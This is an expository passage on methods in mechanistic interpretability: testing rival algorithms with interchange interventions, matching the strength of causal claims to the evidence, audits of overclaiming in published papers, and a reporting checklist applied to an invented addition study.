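Logical tasks often have fewer useful swaps. The formula in Li and colleagues' task, "(P and Q) or R", is equivalent to "(P or R) and (Q or R)". If a location holds "P and Q" in one algorithm and "P or R" in its rival, the two algorithms predict different outputs in only 31 percent of random swaps. One useful swap takes the value from a source where P, Q and R are all false and puts it into a base where only R is true. The first algorithm still gives True because R is true in the base, but the rival gives False because its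 value for "P or R" is now False.

Li and colleagues found a location that carries "P and Q" almost perfectly, and therefore conclude that their network uses the first formula. Their published searches cover that formula's variables but not the rival's, "P or R" and "Q or R". Méloux and colleagues often found two algorithms in one network, so the rival's variables would be worth searching for too.

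Once the researcher has a set of useful swaps, they should test both algorithms on the same pairs of inputs. Suppose the algorithms make the same prediction for 900 of 1,000 swaps, and the network matches it in 870 of these. These 900 swaps can't show which algorithm is better. In the other 100, the network matches algorithm A 80 times, algorithm B 12 times and neither 8 times. Both overall accuracies look respectable, at 95 and 88 percent. But when the algorithms disagree, the network matches A in 80 of the 92 swaps where it matches either one, which would almost never happen by chance.

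If useful swaps are rare, the researcher can run only those. If there are none, the two algorithms make the same predictions for every swap of this variable, and the researcher has to swap a different variable or several at once.

The comparison is harder if the algorithms use different alignments, because each alignment needs its own swap and the network may match both predictions or neither. The searches for the two alignments should use the same type of alignment, training data and number of attempts. Otherwise, one algorithm may win only because its search was better or because it gained more from a flexible alignment.

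Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, compared rivals in roughly this way. They trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, x, y and z, and searched every layer for each number, each sum of two numbers, and the total. They could find the three separate numbers up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y scored higher than y + z or x + z, probably because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y.

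But none of these partial sums was accurate enough in the middle layers to describe the network by itself. The total scored 100 percent in every layer, but it is the least informative hypothesis, because it means only that the network somehow produces the answer. A researcher who went by score alone would still have chosen it.

### Combining algorithms across inputs

Pîslar and colleagues suspected that the network was at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. So they combined several algorithms into one and assigned each input to the algorithm that described it best. For instance, a combined algorithm could add x and y first when x is small, and y and z first when x is larger. They assigned any input that no algorithm described well to a trivial algorithm that specifies no intermediate steps.

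This creates a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm guarantees perfect accuracy but gives zero coverage, while assigning every input to one detailed algorithm gives full coverage, usually at lower accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum accuracy, then used a graph much like Li and colleagues' to assign as many inputs as possible without falling below it. Their graph gives a pair of inputs half credit if the swap works in only one direction.

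They also tested the method on 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the part in brackets and then apply the outer "not", or first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". When they required 100 percent accuracy, one combination of algorithms covered 88 percent of the expressions, while each of its parts covered less than half. When they required only 80 percent, every algorithm they compared covered all 64 expressions on its own. A study with an 80 percent cutoff would therefore have accepted variables from both ways of solving the task.

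Coverage can make a combined algorithm look more complete than it is. Accuracy is measured only on swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm, so it doesn't show what happens when a value from one algorithm's inputs is swapped into the other's. If one algorithm covers 50 percent of the inputs and another covers 25 percent, total coverage is 75 percent, but only about 31 percent of all possible input pairs fall within the same algorithm.

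There may also be no rule a person could state for which inputs are assigned to which algorithm. With only 64 inputs and many candidate algorithms, some inputs will fit one of them by luck. Researchers could test this by running the same assignment procedure on algorithms that the network almost certainly doesn't use. If those reach similar coverage, the original combination's coverage is mostly luck. If they don't, a classifier like Li and colleagues' could help find what the inputs in each group have in common.

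## Wording the claim to match the evidence

Once researchers have a score, a lower bound and a list of failures, they still have to describe the result in words. They need very different evidence depending on whether they claim that a layer affects the network's answer, that an algorithm predicts the results of most swaps, or that the network implements the algorithm.

### Four claims of rising strength

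| Claim | Evidence it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence:** this part of the network affects the behavior | Changing the part has a larger effect than a matched control | A random change of the same size does as much |
| **Prediction:** on stated inputs, the algorithm predicts interventions to within a margin | A lower confidence bound above the required accuracy, on new inputs | An intervention that changes nothing would also pass |
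| **Comparison:** the algorithm predicts them better than named rivals | Swaps on which the algorithms disagree, after equally thorough searches | The rivals got a weaker search, or no swap separates them |
| **Implementation:** the network implements the algorithm | All of the above for every variable, a stated limit on alignments, and evidence that the network uses the aligned parts in ordinary runs | The network works about as well without those parts, or a step was never tested |

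Influence is the easiest claim to support, but researchers can easily overinterpret it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose removal damaged arithmetic with clock times much more than it damaged other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal activations on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. These results show that the heads influence clock arithmetic, but they don't establish that the heads signal whether to add or subtract.

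To test this, Quirke moved activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.21, compared with 1.34 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The activations therefore seem to carry general information about the source prompt, not the operation. The heads affect time arithmetic, but this evidence doesn't support a claim about what they compute.

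A claim of implementation is much harder to support, partly because the word has a strict meaning. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that compares pairs of objects and treats one unequal pair as equal. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm that includes the same mistake. The simpler algorithm without the mistake may still explain the network better. But if intervention accuracy is below 100 percent, researchers can claim at most approximate implementation under the alignment they tested.

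Researchers who say a network "implements" an algorithm also have to state which alignments they allowed, since the word conveys very little if there was no limit. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept a minimal definition of implementation that allows any alignment, but they also expect a good explanation to predict behavior on new inputs. For example, if a child matches pairs of shapes and faces using a general algorithm, the child should also be able to match pairs of arrows.

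Finally, researchers need evidence that the network uses the aligned part when nobody intervenes. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable that records whether to carry a one. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found an alignment for this variable that let them control the tens digit. For example, a successful swap changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two directions the alignment had found, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right. This is strong evidence against claiming that the model carries ones this way, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores these directions, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

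### Two audits of published papers

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often interpretability papers use stronger language than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated both the wording and the method on Judea Pearl's three-level scale. The lowest level covers associations, the middle level the effects of interventions, and the highest level counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case. They also gave the highest rating to wording that suggests a complete or unique mechanism, such as "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit".

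Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 percent were worded at a higher level than the method supported (95 percent interval about 44 to 63 percent). Most of these were one level too high, typically because researchers had changed some activations, measured the effect and then described a mechanism. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

The 53.5 percent figure is not very reliable. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original ratings with human oversight. When seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, rated every claim again, their agreement on the wording was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. In this automated repeat, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the wording as overstated in 41.9 percent of claims. The original figure also fell to 47 percent when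 Joshi and colleagues excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases.

Hedges also didn't affect the ratings, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The audit therefore measures how a reader could understand the wording, not what the authors meant. Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

Their paper is also inconsistent about interchange interventions. The instructions for raters put these interventions at the middle level and "encodes" at the highest, so an author who reports high intervention accuracy and writes that the network "encodes" a variable has overstated the evidence. But the checklist for authors puts interchange interventions at the highest level and "encodes" at the lowest, so the same claim is acceptable. The raters' ranking is easier to defend, because a successful intervention doesn't show that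 the network normally uses the variable.

In May, Lin and Liu (2026) asked in another paper titled *Position* whether authors state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Researchers who use a learned alignment, for instance, assume that the search found a real correspondence rather than one that the training produced. Lin and Liu reviewed ten papers, including the one that introduced distributed alignment search and the study of Alpaca. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separately stating its assumptions, and three others did so with caveats.

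Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover different methods, and one person rated them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. Two other people then rated 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract wouldn't normally contain such a section, so this result adds very little. A paper can also state its assumptions clearly without a separate heading.

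The two audits are reasonable evidence that authors often claim more than they have shown, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often.

### Guidelines that could become pass marks

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and to list its assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would test each main assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it. Lin and Liu recognize that these sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substance.

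In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (June 2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues called for guidelines that researchers would develop and revise together on a public platform. They cite three precedents. MIAME lists the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and High Integrity C++ is a set of programming rules for reliable software in cars and aircraft. Lan and colleagues want "guides, not doctrines", and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

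The history of fit indices suggests that this warning may not be enough, since Hu and Bentler's cutoffs became pass marks despite their cautious wording. Some of Lan and colleagues' own examples could also become pass marks. One is a sketch of letter grades for circuits, with fixed values such as 0.95 and 0.90 on a score for how free a circuit is of unnecessary parts. Another is a tool that uses a language model to check whether an explanation contains evidence for each guideline. A toy explanation passed eight of ten items. An explanation could probably pass an item by describing a badly designed test.

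Counting passed checks also hides how much a single failure can matter. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a study about detecting heart attacks. The data, baselines and reproduced results are all in order, but the auditors reject the central claim because the study's score makes some components look important when they have no real influence on the decision.

Grading evidence can mislead in a similar way. Quirke ranks four tests, from necessity at the bottom to transfer to another prompt at the top. Sutter and colleagues' carry directions do well on a version of the top test, because swapping them between prompts works, but poorly on the bottom one, because the model adds almost as well without them. Researchers should therefore report the result of each test instead of only the highest one passed.

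*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats a claim's hypothesis, strength, scope and status (such as "possible" or "demonstrated") as separate things to adjust. Authors with incomplete evidence can then limit a claim to certain inputs or replace "implements" with "predicts". Either change is more informative than adding "may".

### A reporting list, applied to one study

People are less likely to treat a reporting list as a pass mark if its entries are numbers and descriptions instead of yes-or-no answers. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) provides such a template, with entries for the claim, the behavioral and causal evidence, the scope and any unresolved caveats.

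The table below gives a similar list for intervention accuracy and applies it to an invented study. The study claims that a language model "implements left-to-right addition" and reports an intervention accuracy of 96 percent. The model adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 99. The proposed algorithm computes x + y and then adds z.

| What to report | The invented study |
|---|---|
| Variables swapped | Only x + y |
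| Inputs and swaps | One prompt format; 2,000 new pairs of inputs; half the swaps should change the answer |
| Alignment and search | A rotation trained on other pairs in each of 12 layers; the best one, in layer 7, frozen before the test |
| Accuracy required, set before the test | Above 90 percent on swaps that should change the answer |
| Result | 1,920 of 2,000 overall (96 percent); 930 of the 1,000 that should change the answer (93 percent, with a lower bound of 91.5) |
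| Baselines and ceiling | Doing nothing scores about 50 percent overall and close to 0 on swaps that should change the answer; the same search on an untrained copy scores 3 percent on those swaps; the model's ordinary accuracy is 99 percent |
| Where it fails | Among swaps that should change the answer, 440 of 500 succeed when the source's x + y is 100 or more, and 490 of 500 when it is smaller |
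| Rivals | Adding y + z first scores 85 percent, after a search of one layer |
| Removing the aligned part | Ordinary accuracy falls from 99 to 97 percent; removing a random part of the same size changes nothing |
| Not tested | Numbers written as words, other prompt formats, other models |

The study supports the prediction claim because the lower bound is above the required 90 percent and neither baseline comes close on the swaps that should change the answer. The study also supports the influence claim, since a random disturbance would almost never produce exactly the predicted sum.

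It doesn't support the comparison claim, because the authors searched 12 layers for x + y but only one for y + z. The implementation claim fails too. Without the aligned part, the model still gets 97 percent of sums right, so it can evidently reach most answers another way. The authors may publish this sentence:

> When the model added three numbers from 1 to 99 in one prompt format, an algorithm that first computes x + y predicted the model's answer in 93 percent of the layer-7 swaps that should change that answer (95 percent lower bound: 91.5 percent). The figure was only 88 percent when the source's x + y was 100 or more.

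Right after this sentence, they should report the effect of removing the aligned part, because readers might otherwise conclude that the model normally adds this way. If an equally thorough search for y + z did clearly worse on swaps where the two algorithms give different answers, they could add that x + y predicts the model better than y + z. Before writing "implements", they would also need to explain how the model adds so well without the part that supposedly holds x + y.
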